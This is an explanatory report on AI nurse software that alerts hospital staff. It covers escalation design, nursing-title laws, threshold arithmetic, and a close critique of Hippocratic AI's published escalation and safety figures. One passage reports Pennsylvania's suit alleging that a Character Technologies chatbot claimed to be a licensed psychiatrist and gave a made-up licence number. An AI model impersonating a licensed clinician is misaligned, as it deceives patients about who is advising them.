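# AI nurses that alert care teams: human oversight, escalation, activity logs and responsibility for missed alerts

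## What an AI nurse does and how its alerts reach people

An AI nurse is software that does some of the work nurses usually do, such as monitoring patients or talking with them. It holds no nursing licence. Hospitals use such software to phone people after they go home, to recalculate each patient's risk of collapse through the night, and to detect when a frail patient starts to climb out of bed. When something looks wrong, the software sends a message, called an alert, that starts the handover of the case to a human, either at once or for later review. This handover is called escalation. The software may never send the alert, the hospital's phones may never deliver it, or the person who reads it may do nothing. Any of these failures can leave the patient without help.

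A telephone or video agent talks with patients using a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce replies. It might ask a patient about pain, fever and tablets a few days after surgery. Walker's *Digital Defense Toolkit* lists some routine tasks that vendors advertise for such agents, including going over common drug toxicities, giving lifestyle advice and picking out laboratory values outside the normal range. The agent has only the information that the patient gives it and that the hospital has loaded beforehand. It escalates by transferring the call to a human or flagging the transcript for someone to read.

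A deterioration score estimates the chance that a patient will soon get dangerously worse. Software computes it from the blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results in the electronic health record, without interacting with the patient. Some scores come from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in the records of past patients. Others are older and simpler, such as the Modified Early Warning Score, which adds up points by rules that experts fixed in advance. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) leaves these scores out of its inventory of AI tools because their rules are fixed. For the staff who receive the alerts, the difference is small, because both kinds of score trigger a call when they rise above a threshold.

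Cameras and wearable sensors supply data that nobody has to type in. Computer vision software turns video of a room into a label such as "patient leaving bed", and a wristband or chest patch can send pulse and breathing data continuously. These systems monitor patients constantly but collect only a few kinds of data, so a camera system that detects a fall may not have access to the blood test result that explains it.

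### The dispute over the word "nurse"

The terms "virtual nurse" and "AI nurse" are not used consistently. Walker treats "AI virtual nurse" as a label that technology companies created for chatbots with an avatar made to look like a clinician. On hospital wards, "virtual nurse" often means a person working remotely. Wells and Park open with Susan, a fictional nurse based on several real nurses' experiences, who deals with both kinds in one shift. A virtual nurse, whose name and location she never knows, sends her to a patient at risk of falling. Later, a patient throws a shoe at the screen showing the "AI nurse" after the system fails to make out his accent.

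Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that nurses in Oregon had grown anxious after a technology company announced a $9-an-hour AI program that could take over work normally done by nurses earning ten times as much. Travis Nelson, a nurse and Democratic state representative from Portland, responded with a bill to stop any "nonhuman" entity from using the title "nurse".

The law Oregon passed is narrower. Senate amendments in May 2025 removed the general reference to "nurse" and similar titles, and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) now lists eight titles with their abbreviations, including registered nurse (RN), licensed practical nurse (LPN), nurse practitioner (NP) and certified nursing assistant (CNA). The word "nurse" alone is not on the list, although the editor's digest at the top of the bill still implies that it is. According to the legislation tracker Bill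 Sponsor, the House accepted the amendments and the governor signed the bill on June 24, 2025. A chatbot that used the title "RN" would break this law, but one sold as an "AI nurse" would not clearly do so. Other statutes might still apply to it.

Two states closed that gap in 2026. Washington's *House Bill 2155*, in force since June 11, reserves "nurse" and the longer titles for a licensed "human person". It also bars nonhuman entities from using any other words, letters, signs or figures to the same effect. Delaware's *House Bill No. 191*, which the governor approved on April 23, bars nonhuman entities from holding a nursing licence or using any of a list of titles that includes "Nurse" and "Doctor".

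Supporters in Washington argued that patients deserve to know who or what is advising them, and that nobody can hold AI accountable when something goes wrong. The Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report* (2026) records no testimony against the bill. In Delaware, the hospitals' lobby backed that state's bill. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware Healthcare groups support bill that says AI is not a doctor* (2026) quotes the lobby's representative, who hopes AI will take over administrative tasks, which the bill allows. Hospitals had little reason to object, because a title law does not stop anyone from running the same software under another name. The Washington State Nurses Association, which made the Washington bill a priority, claims in *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* that Washington's law also keeps such tools from suggesting they provide "nursing services", but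 those words do not appear in the text that passed.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), operative since January 1, 2026, instead prohibits any term in an AI product's advertising or functionality that implies that a licensed human is giving the care or advice. It also lets licensing boards enforce the state's older title restrictions against companies that develop or deploy AI, and it counts each use of a prohibited term as a separate violation. Whether "AI nurse" implies a human is arguable, since the word "AI" suggests otherwise. A telephone voice that introduced itself as "Sarah, your nurse" would imply a human much more clearly.

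A state may not need a new statute. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The state argues that the company itself practised medicine without a licence, and no court had ruled on that when Manatt Health wrote. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced bills to license AI providers, the reverse of Delaware's approach, but Manatt Health expected neither to advance because both legislatures had adjourned.

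California has since passed a law on what AI may do, as well as what it may be called. According to the law firm Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), Assembly Bill 1979 will bar hospitals and clinics from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people, or letting it direct unlicensed staff to perform them, from January 1, 2027. AI may still provide appointment reminders and patient education. The law seems to allow software that alerts a nurse to look at a patient, but an agent that assesses a caller's symptoms alone and concludes that no human needs to be involved seems more likely to violate it.

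### From a measurement to a bedside

In a hypothetical case, a seventy-year-old woman starts breathing faster at night, two days after an operation. At 2:00 a nursing assistant counts 24 breaths a minute and enters the count in her record. Ward staff are responsible for this measurement, and the hospital's computing department is responsible for the link that carries the data to the software. At 2:01 the software combines the count with her age, pulse and latest blood tests and estimates a 7% chance that she will deteriorate within twelve hours. The developer is responsible for how the model makes that estimate, though the hospital has good reason to check the model on its own patients.

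The hospital has set its threshold at 5%, so an alert goes out. A threshold is the score, rule or judgement above which the software alerts a person. Whoever at the hospital keeps or changes the developer's default has made a clinical choice, even if it looked like a menu setting.

Routing determines who receives the alert. Here it goes to the nurse looking after the woman. Another hospital might send it to a remote team that reads the chart first, or to a rapid response team, whose staff have critical-care skills and come to deteriorating patients outside intensive care. Hospital managers are responsible for choosing the recipient and for what happens when that person is on a break, while the supplier of the messaging system is responsible for delivery. The nurse taps "acknowledge" at 2:09, which stops the alert from passing to a colleague but does not prove that anyone has seen the patient.

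The nurse reaches the bedside at 2:20, and from then on the clinicians are responsible for what is done. She may call a physician, or she may find the patient comfortable and decide not to follow the alert, which is an override. The hospital and the supplier then share the job of keeping the record. Legal liability is a separate matter from this division of tasks. Staff may not even know who is responsible for each task. Wells and Park report that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools and give them no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

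The record has two parts. An activity log stores what the patient did or said, such as her breathing rate and pulse, video of her room, and the transcript of a call. An event log stores what the system and the staff did, including the 7% estimate, the message at 2:01, its recipient, the tap at 2:09, and the visit and its outcome. Suppose the woman had collapsed at 5:00. If the event log held no alert, this would be a missed escalation, meaning that she needed a human but the software didn't alert one. If staff did not receive an alert that was in the log, or did not act on it, this would be an unanswered alert, which a better model would not fix. Investigators need both logs because a missed escalation leaves no alert in the event log and can be found only from the activity log or from what later happened to the patient.

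Developers can also use the logs for retraining, which means changing a model, its rules or its thresholds based on data from its use. But if the nurse gives oxygen at 2:25 and the woman recovers without deteriorating, a careless reader of the logs will count a useful alert as a false alarm. If developers retrain the model on that label, it will estimate a lower risk for the next patient like her.

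### Approval, supervision and review

"Human oversight" can mean prior approval, live supervision or later review, which protect patients in quite different ways. Under prior approval, nothing the software prepares reaches the patient until a person agrees to it. Manatt Health reports that Colorado and Maine passed laws in 2026 requiring this in psychotherapy, where therapists may not let AI generate treatment plans without a licensed professional's review. Under live supervision, the software acts by itself while a person watches or stands ready to take over, as when an AI telephone agent transfers a call to a nurse. Its value depends on how many calls or screens each person covers and whether anything prompts them to look. In later review, someone reads the logs after the call or shift is over. This usually comes too late to help the patient in the log, but it can uncover faults that nobody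 noticed at the time.

When the software sends an alert, a human decides what to do about the patient, so the arrangement resembles prior approval. But nobody approves leaving the other patients without an alert. To check those cases, a hospital needs an audit sample, a set of cases drawn for human review, at random or by a rule, that includes some the software did not escalate.

California's legislators moved between these ideas while drafting Assembly Bill 1979. According to the Medical Board of California (2026), the May 2026 version prohibited clinical decisions based solely on the output of decision-support software and referred to a professional "reviewing and approving" decisions that drew on it, which describes prior approval. The final law, according to Sheppard, asks facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a professional's ability to exercise independent judgement. A hospital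 could probably satisfy this by leaving its nurses free to disagree with the software.

Not every nurse has that freedom now. Walker cites a survey of more than 2,300 California nurses by National Nurses United, a union critical of these tools. Nearly a third said they could not change automated acuity scores, which rate how much care a patient needs, or other automated assessments in the record, although these differed from the nurse's own judgement nearly half the time. A survey by a critical union is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it does show that some hospitals use scores that bedside nurses cannot correct. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* lists continuous monitoring and alerting among the tools already changing nurses' routines, and insists that AI should support clinical judgement, not replace it.

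### Where to set the threshold

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the software raises an alert, and specificity is the share of stable patients for whom it doesn't. Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so the software misses fewer deteriorating patients but raises more false alarms about patients who don't need a human's attention.

If 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, software with 80% sensitivity alerts staff to 16 of them and misses 4. At 90% specificity, it also raises false alarms for 10% of the 980 stable patients, or 98 people. Staff therefore receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are warranted, a positive predictive value of 14%. A higher alert threshold might lower sensitivity to 60% and raise specificity to 97%.

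| For 1,000 patients, 20 of whom deteriorate | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 29 |
| Missed escalations | 4 | 8 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 29% |
| Staff time at 15 minutes an alert | 28.5 hours | about 10 hours |

Software that is right about 90% of stable patients can therefore be wrong in six alerts out of seven, because stable patients outnumber those who deteriorate by 49 to 1. On a sicker ward, where 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 80 true alerts and 90 false alarms, so 47% of alerts would be correct (the positive predictive value). A buyer can thus infer little about one ward from the positive predictive value on another.

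Which threshold is better depends on how bad each error is. Call the patient's estimated risk *p*. An alert costs something if the patient turns out to be stable, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm. Silence costs something if the patient deteriorates, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. The alert is worth sending when silence would cost more, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

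The rule also works when harm is measured in false alarms instead of money. If a hospital considers one miss as bad as 50 false alarms, the rule is to alert whenever the risk exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The table's figures lead to the same choice for that hospital, because the errors at the lower threshold are as bad as 98 + (4 × 50) = 298 false alarms, compared with about 29 + (8 × 50) = 429 at the higher one. The lower threshold adds about 69 false alarms and catches 4 more patients, which is roughly 17 more false alarms for each additional patient caught. A hospital that considers a miss less bad than 17 false alarms should choose the higher threshold.

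For the rule to work, an estimate of 5% must mean that about 5 in 100 such patients deteriorate, and C_miss should count only the harm that a timely alert would have prevented. A telephone agent may not produce a probability. Its threshold can instead be set by an instruction such as "transfer any caller who mentions chest pain", and the same trade-off applies even though the instruction gives no number.

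The cost rule also treats each alert separately, as though someone were always free to answer, and this assumption causes more trouble on a real ward. Suppose the ward can spare 12 hours for alerts and each takes 15 minutes, so staff can answer 48. At the higher threshold, they can answer every alert and reach all 12 of the patients it catches. The lower threshold produces 114 alerts, and if staff answer 48 of them as they come, they will reach only about 7 of the 16 patients it catches. The lower threshold, which the cost rule favours, then helps fewer patients. Answering the highest scores first would do better, but that amounts to raising the threshold by hand, and it is difficult when alerts arrive one at a time.

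The formula can also include D, the value of the work that staff drop to answer any alert, warranted or not. The threshold then rises to (C_false alarm + D) / (C_false alarm + C_miss). If D is twice C_false alarm, the hospital's threshold rises from 2% to about 6%.

Alert fatigue, in which staff respond less often or more slowly because too many alerts are false, also favors a higher threshold. It can set in even when staff have hours to respond. A nurse whose last six alerts were false has some reason to finish what she is doing before she answers the seventh. In the example, the lower threshold catches 16 patients and the higher one catches 12. If staff would answer every alert at the higher threshold but fewer than three in four at the lower one, the lower threshold loses its advantage.

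Staff notice every false alarm but may never notice a miss, so complaints are likely to push the threshold up whether or not the numbers justify it. Finding misses takes deliberate work. At the lower threshold, the software raised no alert for 886 patients, including the 4 it missed, so a random audit of 100 of them would on average include fewer than one miss. Choosing records by a rule, such as reviewing every patient who went to intensive care or died with no alert in the preceding day, finds more misses for the same effort.

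## Hippocratic AI's telephone agents: when a call goes to a human

Hippocratic AI, a company in Menlo Park, California, sells AI nurses that talk with patients by telephone. They check on people with heart failure after a hospital stay, prepare others for a colonoscopy, deliver normal mammogram results and book appointments. The company reports that its software escalated fewer than 8 in every 1,000 connected calls to a human in August 2025, less than a quarter of the rate two months earlier. It presents the fall as a gain in precision, but the published figures could also mean that more patients who needed a nurse did not get one.

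### From a symptom to a nurse

The company calls its system Polaris. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes a main language model that holds the conversation and several specialist models that follow it. Each specialist has a narrow job, such as checking doses or laboratory values, and passes its findings to the main model as extra instructions. By April 2026, when the company published *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), there were more than thirty of these supervising models. The company added them because a single model becomes more likely to drift or leave things out as a call gets longer.

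The escalation specialist in the 2024 design consists of three models. A symptom detector reads every turn of the conversation and has to distinguish a patient with neck pain from one who calls a job "a pain in the neck". When it finds a symptom that might need a human, the system gives the main model a set of predefined follow-up questions to ask. After each answer, a state model checks whether any necessary information is still missing. Once the information is complete, an evaluator decides whether to transfer the call to a nurse or continue the conversation.

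Other supervising models can bring in the escalation specialist. In one of the 2024 examples, a patient reports taking 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day. The medication specialist compares this with a limit of 3,200 mg and calls for human intervention, and the main model offers to connect the patient with a nurse. A blood pressure of 190 is outside a fixed range, so it also brings in the escalation specialist, which still decides whether to transfer the call. If the patient reads out 500, the agent asks whether that was a mistake. A reading of 140 over 90 leads only to a note for the care team.

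A call can reach a human through an immediate transfer during the conversation or a review afterwards, within 24 hours. The April 2026 paper counts both as escalations. In *Polaris 4*, the company's launch post for the fourth version, Mukherjee (2025) calls the immediate route a "warm transfer", a call-centre term for a handover in which the caller stays on the line. The post also shows that the basic design had stayed the same since 2024, with the agent asking clinical follow-up questions before either continuing the call or transferring it.

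Asking questions first spares nurses many pointless calls, but it requires several steps to all work. If the detector, the questioning and the evaluator each handled 95% of serious cases correctly, and their errors were independent, only about 86% of those patients would reach a nurse. A patient may also hang up halfway through the questions. Some specialist models run in parallel with the main model, so their instructions may arrive one turn late, after the agent has replied.

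All of these models depend on the transcript. The speech software can confuse "no" with "now", which matters when the question was about chest pain. Polaris 4 rechecks one-word answers against the rest of the conversation, and Mukherjee and colleagues report that this cut the error rate on such answers from 2.4% to 0.2%.

### What the agents leave to people, and who picks up

Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* lists the work that the company does not give its agents: diagnosing, prescribing, hospice care, mental health disorders and children under two. These limits govern which calls the company sets up, but patients can raise any subject. A woman who answers a call about her mammogram may mention that she has stopped eating since her husband died. The agent then has to recognise that the conversation has moved to a subject it should not handle, so the exclusions depend on the escalation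 system.

The ban on diagnosis has a similar gap. An agent that asks about a symptom and then continues the call has judged that the patient doesn't need a nurse at that moment, even if it never names a disease. California's Assembly Bill 1979 may soon make that judgement a legal question.

Hippocratic AI promises a live handover to "a human nurse", without specifying whether the nurse works for the company, the hospital or a contractor, or how many nurses are on standby at night. Mukherjee and colleagues report that frontline staff at WellSpan Health, a hospital system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, helped to develop the pathways for clinical and urgent calls. This suggests that hospitals arrange at least some of the cover themselves.

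The answer matters because a patient transferred to a busy line gets no help. The company's escalation rates count calls that went to a human or needed to. They don't show how long patients waited, how many gave up, or whether anyone read the other cases within the promised 24 hours. A call that the software correctly escalated but no nurse answered would look like a success in these figures. To find such unanswered alerts, a hospital would have to check its own telephone records.

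### The fall from 3.4% to 0.77%

The April 2026 paper gives escalation rates for June and August 2025 and error rates for the third and fourth versions of Polaris. The table converts these rates to calls to make them easier to compare. The 24-hour row is the difference between the other two escalation rates, and the last row is based on the assumption that the error rate is a share of all connected calls.

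| Per 100,000 connected calls | Polaris 3 (June 2025) | Polaris 4 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate transfers | 1,220 | 260 |
| Reviews within 24 hours | 2,180 | 510 |
| All escalations | 3,400 | 770 |
| Errors by the escalation specialist | 320 | 70 |

In the launch post, Mukherjee credits the accuracy of the clinical models for an escalation rate below 1% and writes that the system escalates only patients who need a clinician immediately. But about two-thirds of the August escalations could wait up to a day, by the later paper's definition.

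A low escalation rate is not by itself evidence of safety, because software that never escalated anyone would have a rate of zero and would miss every patient who needed help. The rate also depends on who is called and why. If the company added a million appointment reminders, its escalation rate would fall even though the software had not changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues report a 0.07% error rate for the escalation specialist, but their safety results don't give a denominator or separate missed escalations from false alarms. Added to the rates for the other two clinical specialists (0.005% for laboratory values and vital signs, and 0.01% for medication), it comes to 0.085%, which is close to the share of connected calls that the paper classes as containing an error, about 0.1%. This suggests that the 0.07% is also a share of connected calls, though the match could be a coincidence.

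If the 0.07% error rate is a share of all calls, and every error was a miss, then 70 patients in every 100,000 calls needed a human and did not get one. If all 770 escalations were warranted, 840 patients needed a human, and the software missed about 8% of them. If only half the escalations were warranted, it missed 15%. If all 70 errors were false alarms, it missed nobody. The same error rate is compatible with all three results because the great majority of callers never needed a nurse, and the calls the software correctly did not escalate count as correct.

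If the error rate includes false alarms, at most 320 of the 3,400 escalations per 100,000 calls in June were false, so at least 3,080 patients needed a human. On the same assumption, at most 840 patients per 100,000 calls did in August. Better software could not have reduced the number of patients who needed a human by nearly three-quarters, so the company must have been making different calls or applying a different standard for who needed a human.

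The company's explanation is that better follow-up questions reduced unnecessary escalations. That would require most of the June escalations to have been false alarms, but an error rate of 0.32% is too low to include that many. The errors would then have to be mainly misses, which would reflect worse on the company and its older version. If 840 patients per 100,000 calls needed a human in June as well, Polaris 3, which was already talking to patients, missed 320 of them, or 38%. Polaris 4 would then be a large improvement.

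Both explanations may be partly true, and the company could settle the question by publishing how many unescalated calls reviewers checked and how many should have been escalated. Mukherjee and colleagues report that all the errors in Polaris 4's clinical specialists fell into the "no harm" category. That is more reassuring if someone found out what happened to the patients afterwards than if a reviewer judged from the transcript that harm was unlikely, since the transcript ends when the patient hangs up.

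The same problem is worse in the comparison with other models. The paper reports an escalation error rate of 7.4% for Polaris's main model without its supervisors and 15.0% for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that Hippocratic AI chose because many voice products use it. Compared with the 0.07% figure, the 7.4% rate makes Polaris look about a hundred times safer with its supervising models than without them.

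But if 7.4% is a share of all connected calls, the main model made 7,400 errors per 100,000 calls. On the most generous reading of the August figures, only about 840 patients needed a human, so at least 6,560 of those errors, or nearly nine in ten, were false alarms. The supervisors would then mainly save nurses from needless transfers. If the company instead tested the main model on calls chosen for their symptoms, 7.4% and 0.07% are shares of different things and their ratio means little. According to the paper, its clinical error rates come from audits of live patient calls, but GPT-4o did not make those calls, and the description of the comparison doesn't explain how the company scored GPT-4o. A newer general model might also do better.

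It would be a mistake to conclude from this that Polaris 4 is unsafe.

The figures are consistent with a very good system, but also with one that fails to transfer one in twelve of the patients who need a nurse.

### WellSpan

Mukherjee and colleagues summarise a 13-month deployment at WellSpan, from September 2024 to September 2025, that shows what the escalation rate means for the staff who take the calls. An agent named Ana held nearly 2 million conversations in that time. Their source is a manuscript submitted for publication whose authors include Meenesh Bhimani, Hippocratic AI's co-founder and chief medical officer, so this is also the company's account.

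Ana first answered questions about opening hours, directions and parking. WellSpan later let it book routine and acute primary care appointments, and it eventually handled more than half of all appointments scheduled by phone. The call centres expanded from covering half of WellSpan's primary care practices to covering all of them. Ana talked for about 850 hours a week, equivalent to the work of 28 full-time staff according to the paper, and fewer than 3% of patients refused to speak with it.

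Handling acute appointments is riskier than giving directions to the parking entrance, because a caller who wants to see a doctor today is more likely to have an emergency and may be describing a heart attack. The paper reports satisfaction scores and staffing gains for WellSpan but no escalation rate or count of missed patients, so readers can't tell whether escalations rose when Ana took on this work, as they probably should have.

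At the company-wide rates, 2 million conversations would produce about 170 escalations a day under Polaris 3 and about 40 under Polaris 4. A hospital could plausibly staff for 40 a day but might struggle with 170. The drop could therefore make patients safer, but only if the calls that are no longer escalated didn't need a human.

In WellSpan's mammogram calls, Ana tried to reach 11,000 patients with normal results, connected with 5,019 and completed the conversation with 2,734. Nearly half of the connected calls therefore ended early, perhaps before the patient could mention a symptom. If the same share of all the company's connected calls ended early, an escalation rate of 0.77% of connected calls would equal about 1.4% of completed calls.

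### Fixed rules and model judgement

In the 2024 design, Polaris leaves the final decision to a model even when a fixed number, such as a blood pressure of 190, triggers the process. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, take the opposite approach with Healink, a system that answers patients' written questions after a medical visit. They developed it with Distinct Healthcare, a clinic group in Shenzhen, China. Before any language model composes a reply, a router checks the message for signs of an emergency, including chest pain, severe bleeding, a severe allergic reaction and suicidal thoughts. If it finds one, it sends the patient straight to a clinician. Healink also hands the conversation to a human when a language model takes too long to respond.

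A hospital can read a list of red flags, test every entry and expect it to work the same way after the next model update. A model's reasoning can't override the alert, and a patient with chest pain doesn't have to answer five questions first. But a rule catches only what somebody thought to write down. A patient with heart failure who says her shoes no longer fit may be retaining fluid, which is a dangerous sign. Mukherjee and colleagues use this as an example of the reasoning they want from Polaris. It wouldn't make sense to escalate every patient with tight shoes, but a model can ask this patient whether she has gained weight or needs more pillows to sleep, and combine answers that would each look harmless alone.

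Rules also produce false alarms. A man who had chest pain before his operation last year, and has had none since, may trigger the same rule as a man who has it now. A model can usually tell these cases apart, but when patients play down their symptoms in answer to follow-up questions, it may give those answers too much weight and not transfer the call to a human.

Whether a fixed rule is worth its false alarms depends on the symptom. Suppose 500 callers in 100,000 mention chest pain and 25 of them need a nurse at once. A rule transfers all 500. A model that catches 92% of the urgent cases and also transfers a tenth of the others would transfer about 71 callers and miss 2 urgent ones. The rule adds about 427 false alarms to catch those 2 patients, or about 214 for each. The hospital in the earlier example, which considered a miss as bad as 50 false alarms, would choose the model. But its figure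 was an average over all kinds of deterioration. Many hospitals would accept 214 false alarms to avoid missing one heart attack, though few would accept that many for a sore throat. This is a reason to keep the list of fixed rules short and let a model handle everything else, adding escalations but never canceling those the rules require.

Healink's rules may be less fixed than they sound. Guan and colleagues describe the triggers as hard-coded and claim that they work "regardless of query phrasing", but don't explain how the router recognises a patient who writes that an elephant is sitting on his chest. If the router matches words, it will miss him, and if a model interprets the message, the trigger depends on that model's judgement.

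A later step in Healink looks more dangerous. To stop the model from inventing answers, the system ends the session with an explanatory message when a patient's symptoms do not fit the known diagnosis or when the patient mentions a drug that is not in the record. But a new symptom that doesn't fit the diagnosis can be a sign of a complication, and a patient who has added a drug from the pharmacy may be at risk of an interaction. Unless the router has already caught the emergency, Healink ends the session with patients who may need a clinician. Sending these cases to a person for review would protect against invented answers equally well.

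These two projects do not yet show which approach misses fewer patients. Guan and colleagues tested the quality of Healink's answers, using an automated judge on 400 cases and 16 physicians on 85 cases. They did not measure how many emergencies the router missed or how many false alarms it raised.

### Orchestrators and Polaris 6 Ultra

The April paper describes Polaris 4, whose main model has 300 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Hippocratic AI has since moved to Polaris 5, which it describes as a main model of 700 billion parameters surrounded by specialised ones. On August 13, 2026, Hippocratic AI (2026) announced "Agentic Orchestrators", which coordinate teams of its agents around a goal such as reducing readmissions, deciding which agent contacts which patient, when, and with what message. The agents still run on a main model with more than thirty supervising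 models, whose tasks include escalation.

This adds a decision before the call begins. If the orchestrator ranks a patient as low priority and nobody phones him for a week, no symptom detector can detect his shortness of breath. The escalation rate would not reflect the missed contact, because it counts only connected calls. To find such patients, a hospital would have to look at those the orchestrator did not contact and compare how many came back to the emergency department.

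The company also claims "zero safety issues in production" across more than 250 million patient interactions. This seems to conflict with the escalation errors reported in its April paper, unless the company does not count a missed escalation as a safety issue when reviewers rate it as harmless.

Polaris 6 Ultra followed in November. *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) describes a main model of 671 billion parameters with 30 supervising models and 142 monitors for live calls. The model plans its next sentence while the patient is still hearing the current one, and a portal for clinicians records which risks it flagged or deferred. The company reports an 18-point gain on its own healthcare benchmark, with improvements in escalation to nurses and in handovers. Neither this score nor the August 2025 figures show how often Polaris 6 Ultra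 fails to escalate, because the benchmark does not measure the rate of missed patients and the August figures describe a system two versions older.

The one relevant new figure is the rate of misheard medications or symptoms, which Pennic reports fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls in 2,778 live calls that clinicians reviewed. The lower rate still amounts to 200 mishearings per 100,000 calls, nearly three times the 70 escalation errors in the table above. Many of the mishearings will be trivial, and the agent may clear up others a sentence later. When it doesn't, the symptom detector works from the wrong words, and so does anyone who later checks the transcript without listening to the recording.

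## How Hippocratic AI reviews call records and uses them to change its models

Hippocratic AI learns from test calls and from live calls with real patients. In the test calls, licensed clinicians play patients and grade the agent's answers. Patients on live calls can rate how pleasant the call was, but they usually can't tell whether the advice was correct, so someone else has to find the errors.

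Mukherjee and colleagues describe three tiers of human review for test calls. The clinician who makes the call flags anything that seems unsafe. In-house nurses decide whether each flagged concern is valid and how serious it is, and physicians decide the complex cases. After release, language models that the company trained on clinicians' labels score every call. Reviewers also search transcripts, escalation logs and incident reports for rare failures, and human experts recheck the forms the agent filled in on a random 2.5% of live calls.

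| Reviewer | Calls | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed clinicians playing patients | Test calls | Each answer, on a five-step scale from correct to potentially fatal |
| In-house nurses | Test calls that a clinician flagged | Whether the concern is valid, and how severe it is |
| Physicians | Complex cases among the flagged calls | The final judgement on safety |
| Automated raters | Every call | Tone, coherence, clarification, adherence to policy |
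| Human form reviewers | A random 2.5% of live calls | Every entry in the form |
| Retrospective reviewers | Transcripts, escalation logs, incident reports | Rare or new kinds of failure |

None of these reviewers has the stated job of reading a random sample of live calls to check whether each patient should have reached a nurse. The company's clinical error rates come from audits of live calls, but it doesn't explain in its account of the review process how it picks those calls.

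Client hospitals seem to do most of their work before launch. Nurses, physicians and administrators at WellSpan helped write the conversation scripts and the safety protocols for escalation, and frontline staff created and reviewed test conversations. Mukherjee and colleagues don't mention WellSpan staff checking a sample of live calls afterwards. Duke University (2026) argues that health systems urgently need their own plans to identify and track safety events involving AI. A hospital can also find missed escalations more easily than the company can, because it can see which patients came to its emergency department in the days after a call.

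Checking a sample doesn't have to take many people. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used software that drafts visit notes. Physicians graded 356 of the 7,545 notes for errors and for the harm each error could cause if uncorrected.

### Results of the test calls

The company's main study before release involved 306,965 interactions with 6,527 clinicians, of whom 6,294 were nurses and 233 were physicians. Mukherjee and colleagues report that correct medical advice rose from about 80% in baseline testing to 99.58% in the final version. They also give results for each version of Polaris alongside a score for human clinicians:

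| Advice | Polaris 1.0 | Polaris 2.0 | Polaris 3.0 | Polaris 4.0 | Human clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93.23% | 98.75% | 99.38% | 99.90% | 81.16% |
| Wrong, but harmless | 4.55% | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.10% | 14.72% |
| Risk of minor harm | 1.83% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 4.12% |
| Risk of severe harm | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Risk of death | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

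The harm rows show what harm reviewers thought wrong advice could cause, not actual injuries, and test calls involve no real patients.

Bhimani (2025), in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, gives different numbers in an earlier account of what appears to be the same study, counting 307,038 calls and 6,234 clinicians, including 265 physicians. The later count has more clinicians but fewer physicians, so the company cannot simply have added new data. Polaris 1.0 scores 96.79% in Bhimani's account and 93.23% in the later table. Between Polaris 1.0 and 2.0, the rate of advice that risked severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% in Bhimani's account but fell from 0.32% to 0.10% in the later table. The company may have regraded old calls or counted a different set, but the size of the improvement from the first version to the second differs between the two accounts.

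Mukherjee and colleagues say the study takes place before real-world deployment, which can only mean before the release of each version. Earlier versions had already made more than 1.85 million calls to patients by the time Polaris 3.0 came out, according to Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*. At the lowest severe-harm rate the company has published for those versions, 0.06%, about 1,100 of those calls would have included advice that risked severe harm.

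Hippocratic AI also claims that live performance matches its test results, and its *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* reports zero incidents of harm since the company began. These claims are hard to reconcile. Live calls may have been easier than test calls, but then live performance would not have matched the tests. Human supervisors may have corrected the bad advice, or patients may have ignored it. Some patients may also have come to harm without the company hearing about it.

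The review tiers can also raise the score without any change in the software. In-house nurses review only what a test caller has flagged. They can dismiss a mistaken concern, which raises the share of advice counted as correct, but they don't look for errors the caller missed. If callers noticed only half of all errors, the final version's true error rate would be 0.84% instead of 0.42%.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of an AI tool that advises clinicians in Kenya, used a check that avoids this problem. At least one evaluator graded each of 1,469 real encounters, and a second regraded a random 10% without seeing the first scores. Hippocratic AI could do the same with calls that nobody flagged.

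Scores this close to 100% make it difficult to compare products or versions. In *Evaluating a Medical-Grade Voice AI for Patient and Caregiver Guidance*, nearly 1,000 nurses played patients or caregivers while talking to a different voice agent, and over 97% of their ratings in every area were top ratings. Both products may be good, but nurses playing patients may also grade generously.

Polaris 6.0 has the same 99.90% score as Polaris 4.0. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists adequate statistical power, meaning enough cases to detect a real difference, among the basic requirements of an evaluation study. Hippocratic AI would need about 47,000 calls with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 0.10% to 0.05%. It has 775,000 test calls in total, so it could run a comparison of that size.

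### The 81.16% score for human clinicians

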